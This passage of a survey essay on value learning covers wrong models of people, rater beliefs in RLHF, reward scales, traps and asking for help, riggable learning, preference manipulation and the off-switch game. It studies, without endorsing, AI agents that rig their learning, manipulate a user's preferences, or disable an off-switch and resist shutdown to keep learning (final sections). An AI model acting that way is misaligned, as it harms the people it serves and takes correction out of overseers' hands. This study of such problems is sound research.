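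The designer supplies all these assumptions, and a wrong one may not cause any errors in the agent's predictions. I still trust some more than others. Nearly everyone would agree that people who scream as they fall from a ladder didn't want to fall. The assumptions needed to infer whether people want to live are just as easy to accept, while those needed to infer how people weigh a career against a family are much more open to dispute.

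### Early experiments with wrong models

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere studied how much damage a wrong model does, using small artificial worlds where they knew the true reward function.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person who repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions. Ten features determined how good each action was, and the person's orders followed the exponential model with β equal to one half. The robot could obey or act on what it inferred the person wanted. With a correct model, a robot that acts on its average estimate of the person's preferences never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys, and it does better whenever the person makes mistakes. It ends up obeying only the orders that are best for the person.

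Milli and colleagues then gave the robot wrong models. When the model left out some features people cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient and did little harm. A wrong value of β had no effect on a robot that used only the preferences that best explained the orders, because the error scaled all its estimates by the same factor and didn't change its ranking of actions. A robot that also used a prior could go wrong, since β determines how much weight the robot gives an order relative to the prior.

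The paper also proposes a warning test. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether, judging from each order alone, it would have chosen the same action. If it often wouldn't, it is probably missing features it needs to explain what people want, so it goes on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than a robot without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The test wouldn't catch the error about cake, because an order for cake makes sense to a robot that thinks the person likes cake.

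Freedman and colleagues studied a different mistake, being wrong about which options the person had. In their example, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. With β equal to 2 and a 1-point difference between the packs, one purchase raises the robot's confidence in this conclusion from 50% to 88%. If it had known that the shopper saw only one pack, it would have stayed at 50%, because the purchase would have had probability 1 under both hypotheses.

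To measure the harm, Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across four 20-by-20 grids, with patches of lava to avoid and a goal worth 2 points. The robot's prior was uniform and included the true reward function, so any loss came from the observation model. They sorted the errors into five classes, based on how the person's real options overlapped with those the robot assumed and which of the two sets included the best route. They ran 24 trials of each class and compared the robot's results with those it would have achieved knowing the person's real options.

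The median loss was zero in every class, so a typical error didn't change the robot's route enough to matter. But in one class the average loss was 2.06 points and the largest was 24.7. There, the person never considered the best route, the robot thought they had, and the person also had options the robot didn't know about. In a related class, where the robot knew all the person's options but imagined extra ones, the average loss was 0.23 points and the largest was 1.6.

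The worst cases arose when the person picked the better of two bad routes but the robot assumed that all the alternatives were better. Of the routes the robot considered, the person's was the longest and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long trips and lava. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might, and so missed one that avoided the lava. The robot lost 0.67 points because of this small misunderstanding.

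Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming that people have many options, because this makes the worst class of error less likely. This advice has limits, since in their own peanuts example the robot went wrong by assuming that the shopper had more options than were available.

Hong and colleagues asked more generally whether a slightly wrong model of people leads to a slightly wrong reward function. Their first result shows that the error can be large when actions vary continuously. For any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as you like, but for whom the squared error in the agent's estimate of the reward is more than half the largest possible between any two candidate reward functions. This person is somewhat contrived, since their behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the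 agent happened to see.

The second answer is more hopeful. Suppose that, for any action, the probability of taking it has a single peak as the reward function varies, and falls away steeply enough on both sides. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

where D measures how far people's behaviour differs from the model on average, and c measures how steep the peak is. Halving D halves the bound, so work on better models of people should pay off. The condition does fail in some simple cases, and Hong and colleagues give a navigation problem where it does.

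The bound can also be very loose for people who plan far ahead. One bias in the paper is short-sightedness, in which each step of delay reduces a reward's value more than it should. Suppose there are five possible actions, no reward is larger than 1, and a person keeps 49% of a reward's value per step while the model uses 50%. The formula then limits D to about 0.4. If the figures are 98% and 99%, the gap is the same but the limit is 500, which guarantees almost nothing.

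Hong and colleagues' experiments fitted the hopeful answer. In three small grids, the simulated person either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or was short-sighted. In a version of the game Lunar Lander, ten real people tried to land a spacecraft on a pad, and often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a model to imitate these players, then had the agent infer the pad's location using assumed models that ranged from nearly optimal play to the imitation. The agent located the pad more accurately when the assumed model was closer to the human one, and no small error in the model produced a large error in the inferred reward.

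This is good evidence against the fear that any error in the agent's model of people ruins what it learns, though each game had only one unknown number. It is also consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify a single true reward function if the agent had the right model of people. Their result concerns an agent whose model is already close to the truth, and by the theorem, the agent can't tell from behaviour alone which models are close.

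### People's beliefs about the machine

Training from human feedback brought these questions into ordinary AI development. In the standard method, people compare pairs of outputs, and a model learns a reward function that explains their choices, typically by applying the exponential formula to each pair. The formula assumes that people judge the outputs they are shown. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether their judgments also depend on what they think the machine can do.

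One example is a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or by a longer, safer one. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly may prefer the short road, and someone who thinks it is clumsy may prefer the long one, even if both care equally about speed and safety. A system that ignores these beliefs will wrongly infer that the two people have different values.

To test this, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, one watched it drift across lanes and crash, and one watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and each pair had one faster clip and one more cautious clip. After removing people who failed attention checks and making the groups equal in size, the researchers had 46 people in each group. They analysed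 only the answers given with extreme confidence.

People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no video. The study therefore shows that beliefs about a machine can change the feedback people give it, but it doesn't show a large effect.

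In one simulation, an agent learned from a simulated rater's comparisons to cross a 7-by-7 grid with a cliff on one side. It usually scored worse when the rater was wrong about how reliably it moved. An agent that moved reliably averaged 7.9 when the rater knew this, but 3.5 when the rater thought half its moves would be random. An agent whose moves were random half the time scored −7.4 with a rater who knew this and −8.5 with one who expected no random moves, because it then learned to walk too near the cliff. However, an agent with 10% random moves did best with a rater who assumed none.

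The researchers recommend telling raters about the machine's limitations, or showing them its current behaviour as training goes on. This sensible approach changes raters' beliefs about the machine to fit the observation model. The alternative is to change the model to include each rater's beliefs. Raters may also see less than the machine does, which is a separate problem for human oversight.

A machine that learns from feedback can confuse means with ends in a similar way. Suppose someone approves whenever their savings grow, and the machine infers that every £100 in the account is worth 1 point. The person is saving for a holiday that costs £2,000 and is worth 10 points to them. The machine calculates that booking it would lose 20 points and gain 10, so it never books the holiday.

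Nobody has a complete list of what a full observation model must include, and the list is still growing. According to Christiano, Russell accepts that inferring goals may be hard in the limit, but believes that cognitive science may keep up with AI, so that people would always understand human values well enough to be happy with machines acting on the best current guess. Christiano finds this mostly plausible if the approach only has to work for a short time, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science themselves.

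Hong and colleagues' results partly support Russell, since they suggest that each improvement in the model of people makes the inferred reward more accurate. Automated research could also run huge numbers of experiments like the one with the fruit on the counter. But an AI system doing that research would need normative assumptions too, and someone would have to check that people accept the ones it chose. The machine's guess about what people want also has to be good enough for whatever the machine can do at the time. A model good enough for choosing a dessert may be far too inaccurate for an agent that can redesign a city, and AI could gain such powers faster than anyone can improve the model.

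## Choosing how the agent acts on an uncertain belief

Even an agent with a good observation model ends up with only a list of reward functions and a probability for each, so its designers still have to decide how it uses that list to choose actions. The usual rule is to maximise expected reward, and under an exact prior no other policy does better on average. But the rule assumes that it makes sense to add rewards from different reward functions, and that people's preferences stay the same whatever the agent does. If the prior is wrong, the agent may also do something irreversible before it discovers the error.

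### Comparing points across reward functions

The agent with ten units of resources was 90% sure that only output matters, and protected people only if their loss without protection, L, was greater than 10. Suppose someone now multiplies every score in the output-only function by 100. Taken alone, that function still expresses exactly the same preferences, since it ranks plans in the same order and accepts the same gambles. But the agent's two plans now have these expected rewards:

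- With no protection, 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × (10 − L) = 901 − 0.1 × L.
- With 1 unit of protection, 0.9 × 900 + 0.1 × 9 = 810.9.

The agent's probabilities are the same as before, but it now protects people only if L is greater than 901. Multiplying by k instead of 100 gives a threshold of 9k + 1.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives a cruder example. An agent can bake one cake or kill three people, and it thinks it equally likely that it should produce cakes or that it should produce deaths. With one point per cake or death, it kills three people, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.5 × 1. If each death were worth a quarter of a point instead, it would bake the cake. The theorem about exact priors doesn't determine which scale is right, because it averages rewards over many draws of θ and so assumes a common scale.

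Philosophers have the same difficulty when they are unsure which moral theory is true, and they have proposed several ways to put theories on one scale. A simple one is to rescale every function so that the worst possible outcome is 0 and the best is 1. In the ten-unit example, the agent then protects people once L exceeds 91. But if the hypothesis that includes the loss has a probability below 1 in 11, the agent leaves people unprotected however large L is, because the rescaled loss can't exceed 1. Rescaling therefore removes the protection that Armstrong hoped a steep loss would give when the true candidate has little weight.

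Designers could equalise the spread of scores across outcomes instead of the range. The scale would then depend on which outcomes they count, so adding a thousand slight variations on one harmless plan would change how much weight the agent gives everything else. They could also choose a good and assume it is worth the same under every candidate, as the original example does with a unit of output. But if one candidate describes people who hardly care about that good, everything else those people care about gets a huge score.

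Human error rates are another possible way to set a common scale, since in the exponential model of choice they indicate how many points are at stake. But behaviour reveals only the product of β and the reward, so this method works only if people are equally reliable under every candidate reward function. The agent also can't simply treat the scale as one more unknown, because the largest candidate scale dominates the average even when it is very unlikely. If the agent gives a 1% probability to the output-only function being 100 times larger, the threshold for L nearly doubles, from 10 to about 19. If it gives the same probability to the function being a million times larger, the threshold rises to about 90,000.

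An agent that serves several people has this problem even if it knows exactly what each of them wants. Suppose Anna prefers soup by 1 point and Ben prefers curry by 1 point. Doubling Ben's scores would make curry win, and his choices are consistent with either set of scores. Rescaling both people's scores to the same range gives them an equal say, but then a diner with a fatal allergy counts no more than a fussy one. If the agent instead infers how much people care from how often they make mistakes, careless people seem to care less. Using only each person's ranking doesn't solve the problem either, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings meets a short list of modest conditions. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) take some comfort from the fact that societies manage to live with results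 like Arrow's.

The choice of scale matters only where the candidates rank the actions differently. If the designer puts the loss in both hypotheses and L is greater than 1, protecting people is better under each of them, and no rescaling can reverse that. So besides raising the probability of the right answer, the background fact that people don't want to be killed lets the agent act on it without an exchange rate between the candidates, provided every candidate gives it enough weight.

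### Actions that cannot be undone

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes two worlds that look alike at the start. In one, action a earns a point at every step, and action b leads to a state that earns nothing forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't guarantee a good result, because it can only learn what an action does by trying it. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees assume there are no traps, or that someone resets the agent after each attempt. In a world with traps, the more general of these algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter.

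Kosoy's solution is to let the agent hand a step to a human adviser. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It picks one at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while before picking again. It takes each planned step only if the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on its list. Otherwise, the adviser takes the step and the agent learns from it. The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a set level, because a very unlikely one could otherwise keep it deferring to the adviser forever.

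Suppose a kitchen robot finds two unlabelled jars, one of flour and one of rat poison. It has two hypotheses about which jar holds the flour, and under each the adviser uses only that jar. Neither jar passes the check, so the robot lets the adviser choose. The adviser reaches for the left jar, which rules out the hypothesis that the flour is on the right, and the robot can bake by itself from then on.

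The guarantee limits how far the agent's average reward can fall short of the best possible, and this bound goes to zero as the agent plans further ahead. Planning 10,000 times further ahead cuts the bound to a tenth, while the number of steps the adviser has to take grows only about tenfold. But a hundred times as many hypotheses make the bound over a thousand times larger. The guarantee also requires an adviser who never enters a trap and who has at least a small chance of taking the best action in every situation. That is plausible for baking, but much less so for a task no person knows how to do, where an adviser's chance of finding the best action may be close to zero.

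In Kosoy's theorem the reward function is the same under every hypothesis, so the agent learns how the world works, not what people want. A value learner could still use the check, which depends on what the adviser would do and not on any score. But it would then rely on its model of the adviser and face all the problems of observation models again.

Some condition of this sort seems unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in general an agent must either keep asking its mentor at a steady rate or, in the worst case, be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Catastrophe can become nearly certain over time even if the average daily risk shrinks towards zero. For example, if the risk on day t is 1/t, starting from day 2, the chance of getting through T days without a catastrophe is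 only 1/T.

They solve this by assuming that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. The agent asks for help when a situation is unlike any it has asked about. Its total extra risk and its rate of asking then both go to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward in a world with infinitely many states, which Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover. The agent needs no prior, but it is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as its mentor, while Kosoy's can do better than its adviser. It may also take a very long time to reach that level. Ignoring constants, the bound on its average shortfall drops to a tenth after 10,000 steps if one number describes each situation, but only after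 10²² steps if each situation takes ten numbers to describe.

In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Michael Cohen argues that a value-learning agent can't be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1, even if it knows exactly what counts as evidence about human values. The agent can learn almost any utility function, so some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a computer's memory, and there is a tiny chance that they will write exactly that sequence. In the long run, Cohen expects the agent to learn how often bits flip and allow for them. Cohen is happy to accept the risk from cosmic rays, but wants to know what guarantee stronger than long-run safety designers could aim for.

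In the comments, Kosoy replied that delegative learning is safe in the early steps as well as in the long run, because its bound covers both. Another commenter objected to the post's title, because the lack of a stronger proof doesn't show that value learning can't do better. It might be possible to prove that the agent is very probably close to the best policy by a given time. A third expected the agent to need more and more evidence to change its mind as its data accumulates. If this halves the chance of a fatal corruption every day, the chance over the agent's whole lifetime is only twice the chance on the first day.

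These objections refute the title but not the literal claim, because a bound on expected loss still permits a small chance of disaster. A designer could try to block Cohen's example by assigning zero probability to everyone being better off dead, but that would break Russell's rule against zeros, and cosmic rays could also flip the bits that store the prior. The early period is a more practical worry than cosmic rays, because a long-run guarantee does not prevent the agent from killing people in its first week.

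If the prior is exact, an agent that maximises expected reward already asks whenever asking is worth it, so making it delegate more often lowers expected reward. In the example with peanuts and a sleeping family, requiring the robot to wake someone and ask loses 1 point per dinner but prevents 10,000 severe allergic reactions in a million homes.

### Learning processes the agent can rig

Letting an agent ask about human preferences helps only if the agent has an incentive to ask. Armstrong's cake-or-death agent can ask whether cake or death is right, and in one version it can already predict that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't, its values stay evenly split and it can kill three people and score 1.5, so it doesn't ask. This happens because the agent has a rule that changes its values only when it actually hears the answer. The kitchen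 robot wouldn't reason this way, because if it knew the person would say "curry", it would already believe that the person wants curry.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) precisely defines what can go wrong. In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. If the career is the right one, banking earns 10 points and medicine earns 1.

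A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't affect, so that its observations merely reveal them. The child's learning process is uninfluenceable if the child knows that both parents would name the same career but doesn't know which one. A process is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent expects to end up with, on average, is the same under every policy. If each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, the process is unriggable because the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is *riggable*, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

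An agent with a riggable process may accept a sure loss. Suppose asking the mother lowers the score by 1 under either career. The child still asks her and scores 9, because asking the father would score only 1. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is sure to be worse under every reward function it might learn. Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In the researchers' example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

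They also trained agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each move lost the agent 0.1 points, and the mother's answer counted as correct. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided them. It still gave banking half the weight and went for the money, expecting 4.9 points but scoring −0.1. An agent that used the answer it knew the mother would give took the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 points but scored 2.45, while the agent that asked the mother scored 5.0.

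The second agent illustrates a general repair, which is to define the right reward function by what would have happened under some fixed policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from that message about what people would have written. Designers must define the fixed policy, and terms such as "asking" and "parent", in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

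An agent in an assistance game can't rig the learning process if its model is right. The person's θ is fixed before play and everything the person says is only evidence about it, so the agent can't change θ by asking a biased source. Rigging becomes possible when designers define the right values as whatever the training process produces, or when the observation model doesn't account for the agent's own effect on people's answers.

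### Preferences the agent can change

Even a perfectly honest learner can face people whose preferences depend on what it does. Carroll and colleagues model this with a reward function that can change at every step, partly in response to the AI. In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob rates this at −100 at first, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more of them at +100. If the AI adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, it loses 100 points on the first step and gains 200 in total on the next two, so over three or more steps it scores highest by converting him.

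Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's preferences should count, and find problems with all of them.

| What the AI maximises | What it does if Bob starts out unconverted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His rating at each moment | Converts him, given at least three steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
| His rating of everything at the end | Converts him, even with only one step | Ignores what he thought before |
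| His rating by his initial preferences | Leaves him alone | Can lock in early views |
| His rating by the preferences he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Can't help him improve on that path |
| His rating at each moment, with a ban on changing his preferences | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
| His rating of the next step alone | Leaves him alone | Limits what the AI can do, and can still favour clickbait |
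| His rating by one set of preferences that designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Someone has to choose |
| A result that no possible version of him considers worse than inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Using a person's initial preferences can also lead the AI to change people, although it looks like the safest of these options. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but will hate it once he is one. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, where he suffers 10 points of misery per step.

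More data about Bob wouldn't settle which version of him counts. Suppose the AI offers him piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and he rates them at −100 until he comes to love them, then at +100. The numbers are the same, but many people would say the AI should persist. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that the same influence can seem desirable in a different story, so the mathematics alone may not be enough to identify the right answer. A "correct belief about human preferences" therefore has to include a judgement about which changes are legitimate, and Shah's argument doesn't include one. His example is relatively safe from this problem. An AI could perhaps persuade people that they don't mind dying, but almost everyone would consider that change illegitimate.

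*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, published in July 2026, avoids the issue by assuming that preferences don't change in response to the assistant. It gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for repeated assistance games. In the long run, the person and the assistant earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

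The paper proves that the players may never learn if preferences can change in response to their earlier moves. Suppose there are three dishes, and the person can give only two signals, such as fetching rice or not. In hindsight, some fixed code would have got the right dish in at least two rounds out of three. But an opponent who sees how the pair has played so far, and sets the person's preference each round, can hold their success rate to one half. This is a worst case, since real tastes don't change to defeat an assistant. Even a method that handled it wouldn't settle what to do about Bob, because the game scores each round by the preference the person has at the time. This scoring rule is the first in the table, and it rewards the AI for converting him.

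A ban on influencing people also prevents useful work if the agent's beliefs were right. Teachers and therapists are useful largely because they change people, so an AI that may never do so can't do their jobs.

### Alternatives to maximising expected reward

Designers who don't trust the prior can also change the rule for choosing actions. Three proposals are easiest to compare using the peanut example. Including peanuts gains 10 points in 99 homes out of 100 and loses 500 in the other, which is 4.9 points better on average than leaving them out. Suppose this time that the robot can't ask.

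In *quantilization*, proposed by the researcher Jessica Taylor, the agent ranks the actions people ordinarily take by expected reward and picks at random from, for example, the top tenth, with common actions more likely than rare ones. No action is then more than ten times as likely as it is among people. If people cause a disaster once in a million choices, the agent does so at most once in 100,000, even if the disaster scores highly on its reward function. Over 10,000 choices, though, the chance of a disaster could still reach almost 10%.

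Suppose ordinary cooks add peanuts to one curry in 50. A robot that picks from the top tenth adds them one time in five. If its prior is correct, it gains 0.98 points on average and gives up the other 3.92. The loss can be much larger when the best plan is one that people would never try, such as an unfamiliar cure for a disease, because the agent won't consider it. In the discussion of Cohen's argument, Kosoy suggested a related rule for delegative learning, in which the agent looks for the best policy that stays sufficiently close to the adviser's behaviour. If the adviser destroys long-term value only slowly, the agent can't destroy it quickly.

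*Worst-case caution* judges each action by the least favourable hypothesis the agent still takes seriously. Here that hypothesis is the allergy, so the robot leaves out the peanuts and gives up 4.9 points. In the ten-unit example, the cautious agent protects people whenever L is greater than 1, even if it thinks the loss is very unlikely to be real. The rule needs a cutoff, because a prior as wide as Russell recommends probably includes some hypothesis under which any given dinner is a disaster. If the cutoff is 1 in 50, the robot ignores the allergy. The rule also needs a common scale, because it compares the worst scores from different reward functions.

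Cohen and Marcus Hutter developed a version of this idea in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent with a mentor will, with a probability as high as its designers want, avoid causing any event of a chosen kind that has never happened before. The agent needs no definition of a bad event. This makes it attractive for preventing human extinction, which has no precedent, because nobody would have to specify how bad extinction is. The agent also does at least as well as its mentor. But good events can be unprecedented too, so an agent with a correct prior would pass up some discoveries it rightly expected. Cohen and Hutter's agent is also an idealisation that can be computed only in very simple settings.

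The third proposal marks down rewards the agent is unsure of. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives each action the score

J = μ / (1 + λ(α × σₘ + β × σₕ))

Here μ is the average of several value estimates, σₘ measures how much the estimates disagree, and σₕ measures how much human raters disagree. The weights λ, α and β determine how heavily disagreement counts, and this β is unrelated to the one in the model of human choice. With Singha's settings, the formula divides μ by 1 + σₘ + σₕ. An action with an average estimate of 10 and a total disagreement of 1 therefore scores 5, which ranks it below an action with an average estimate of 6 and no disagreement.

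Singha tested the method on grids where some squares gave a reward even though the true objective penalised visiting them. On the largest grid, the agent visited these traps 274 times in its last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 for a standard learning agent. In another comparison on a grid of the same size, the counts were 10 and 141. The absolute numbers are therefore hard to interpret, but in both comparisons the method led to about 93% fewer visits. On the smallest grid, the method raised the true return from −19.8 to −4.0. This is still poor, since reaching the goal earned 10 points and an agent that wandered until time ran out would score −4.

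The simulated raters also made the task easier. One of the three gave much noisier ratings on trap squares than elsewhere, so disagreement among the raters showed where the traps were. If raters share a blind spot, they agree there, so the method discounts nothing.

In the same experiment, the cautious agent collected an average observed reward of 1.23, while the standard agent collected 165.87. This suggests that if the tempting squares really had been good, discounting would have made the agent miss more than 99% of the available reward.

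The formula has a more basic problem with losses. Dividing a negative number brings it closer to zero, so disagreement raises the score of a bad action. An action with an expected loss of 10 points and a total disagreement of 9 scores −1, and beats a certain loss of 2. Singha proves that discounting works as intended only where the average value is positive. Adding the same number to every outcome can also change the robot's choice. The peanuts have an average value of 4.9, and their values under the two possibilities have a standard deviation of about 51. If that counts as the disagreement, the peanuts score about 0.09 and plain curry scores 0, so the robot adds the peanuts. If the designer adds 5 points to every outcome, the peanuts score about 0.19 and plain curry scores 5, so the robot leaves them out. An agent that maximised expected reward would make the same choice in both cases.

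Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how wrong the prior might be. Suppose 5% of homes actually have the allergy but the robot still believes it is 1%. Adding peanuts then loses 15.5 points on average. The maximiser takes the full loss, quantilization reduces it to 3.1 points, and worst-case caution avoids it. If the true rate is either 1% or 5%, leaving out the peanuts is better on average when the probability that it is 5% exceeds about 24%.

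But a designer who can state that chance can put it in the prior, and an agent that maximises expected reward will then leave out the peanuts for the same reason. The other rules are most useful against mistakes that no one can put in a prior because no one has thought of them. Designers can't calculate in advance how much caution those mistakes justify, though they can often calculate how much reward the agent will lose by being cautious if there are no such mistakes.

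## Deciding whether people must still be able to switch the agent off

Almost any fixed goal gives an agent a reason to keep running, since it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. Russell and his colleagues hoped that an agent unsure of what people want would have a reason to leave its off-switch alone. Shah accepts that it may lose this reason, but relies on the agent's belief about what people want being correct by then. The builder has to decide whether that is enough, or whether people should be able to switch the agent off whatever it believes.

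### Why an uncertain agent waits for permission

*The Off-Switch Game* describes a robot that is considering a single action. The action is worth U points to a person, and U may be negative. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the switch, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
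- It can propose the action and wait, and the person then allows it or switches the robot off.

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth U or 0, whichever is larger. Waiting is therefore worth at least as much, on average, as acting at once or switching off. Its advantage over acting at once is the probability that the action is bad, multiplied by the average harm when it is.

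Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice says yes 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If Rob is more confident, with a range from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The advantage of asking has dropped from 8 points to half a point. With a range from 0 to 100 it disappears, because Alice would never say no. If being asked annoyed Alice by even 1 point, Rob would still ask in the first case but not in the second.

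Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. Good proved that waiting for free information before deciding never makes a rational agent worse off on average. Whatever the agent learns, it can still take the action that looked best beforehand, and it chooses another only if the evidence makes that one look better. In the hotel example, Rob learns from Alice's answer whether U is positive.

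This works only because the person's decision depends on U. If lightning switched Rob off 40% of the time, whatever the hotel was worth, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Rob would do better to book at once. Someone who presses the switch at random is no more informative than lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off-switch. When the robot's belief follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

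advantage of waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s measures how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's true value, and c is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. If the person is a toddler who presses the switch at random, s is zero, so waiting can only do harm. If the robot is certain, σ² is zero, and waiting can again only do harm unless the person never makes a mistake.

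According to the formula, a designer can make the robot defer more by making it less sure than its evidence warrants, but in this game that also makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with simulated customers and found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

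### The option of learning first

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. Yudkowsky turns this possibility into a general objection in his Arbital article.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI with three candidate reward functions, R₁, R₂ and R₃, each with a probability of one third. No single outcome is nearly the best under all three. The AI comes to favour R₁ and starts to act on it, then sees its programmers walking towards the off-switch. It believes that people know which function is right, so it rules out R₁ and gives R₂ and R₃ a probability of one half each. It now has five policies to choose from:

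1. Continue to maximise R₁.
2. Switch to maximising R₂.
3. Switch to maximising R₃.
4. Maximise the average of R₂ and R₃.
5. Shut down and let people pursue what they want.

Let u be the outcome of the fourth policy, h₂ the outcome people would reach by themselves if R₂ is right, and h₃ the outcome they would reach if R₃ is right. The AI prefers shutting down to the fourth policy when

½R₂(u) + ½R₃(u) < ½R₂(h₂) + ½R₃(h₃)

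Suppose the AI could achieve the maximum score of 100 if it knew which function was right, but its best compromise scores only 50 under each. People would score 60 because they know what they want. The AI therefore shuts down, even though it is much better than people at achieving any particular goal. With a hundred candidate functions that each favored a different outcome, splitting resources evenly might score only 1 under each, and the AI would defer to people who could score 2.

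This argument can still fail with the wrong candidates. If R₂ counts only paperclips and R₃ only staples, filling half the universe with each scores far better than anything people would do, so the AI has no reason to shut down.

Yudkowsky points out that even with better candidates, the AI has a sixth policy. It can avoid shutdown, gather more evidence about which function is right, and then maximise that one. If the time spent learning reduces the final score to 95, the AI keeps running, because 95 is still more than the 60 it expects from people. Adding more candidates lowers the value of a compromise but doesn't remove this option.

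A designer might try to remove it by making the AI believe that it can't learn which function is right. But the AI agreed to shut down only because it thought people would act differently depending on which function was right, and if they would, it can learn by watching them. If people would act the same way under R₂ and R₃, their actions must be reasonably good under both, and the AI can probably find something better under both. If nothing it could observe would help, the AI maximises the average at once, as it would a fixed goal.

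An AI that can foresee all this has a reason to protect itself before it has learned anything. It has a similar reason to stop its designers from replacing its prior with one that would lead to different conclusions. Yudkowsky thinks a solution might require an agent that believes it will go wrong however it reasons about its goal, and that people trying to shut it down are evidence of this. He compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people very well, has announced that the traveller will die in whichever city they choose. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any existing theory of how to reason about the puzzle would produce an agent that accepts shutdown.

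### Whether refusing to shut down is a catastrophe

Rohin Shah had noticed the same gap in the off-switch game. A robot that is confident some action is safe, such as doing nothing, may disable its off switch and watch people until it learns why they wanted to press it. Shah called this "hardly a catastrophic outcome", because the robot does nothing until it has learned how to be useful. In his view, really bad outcomes happen only if the robot becomes confident in the wrong reward function.

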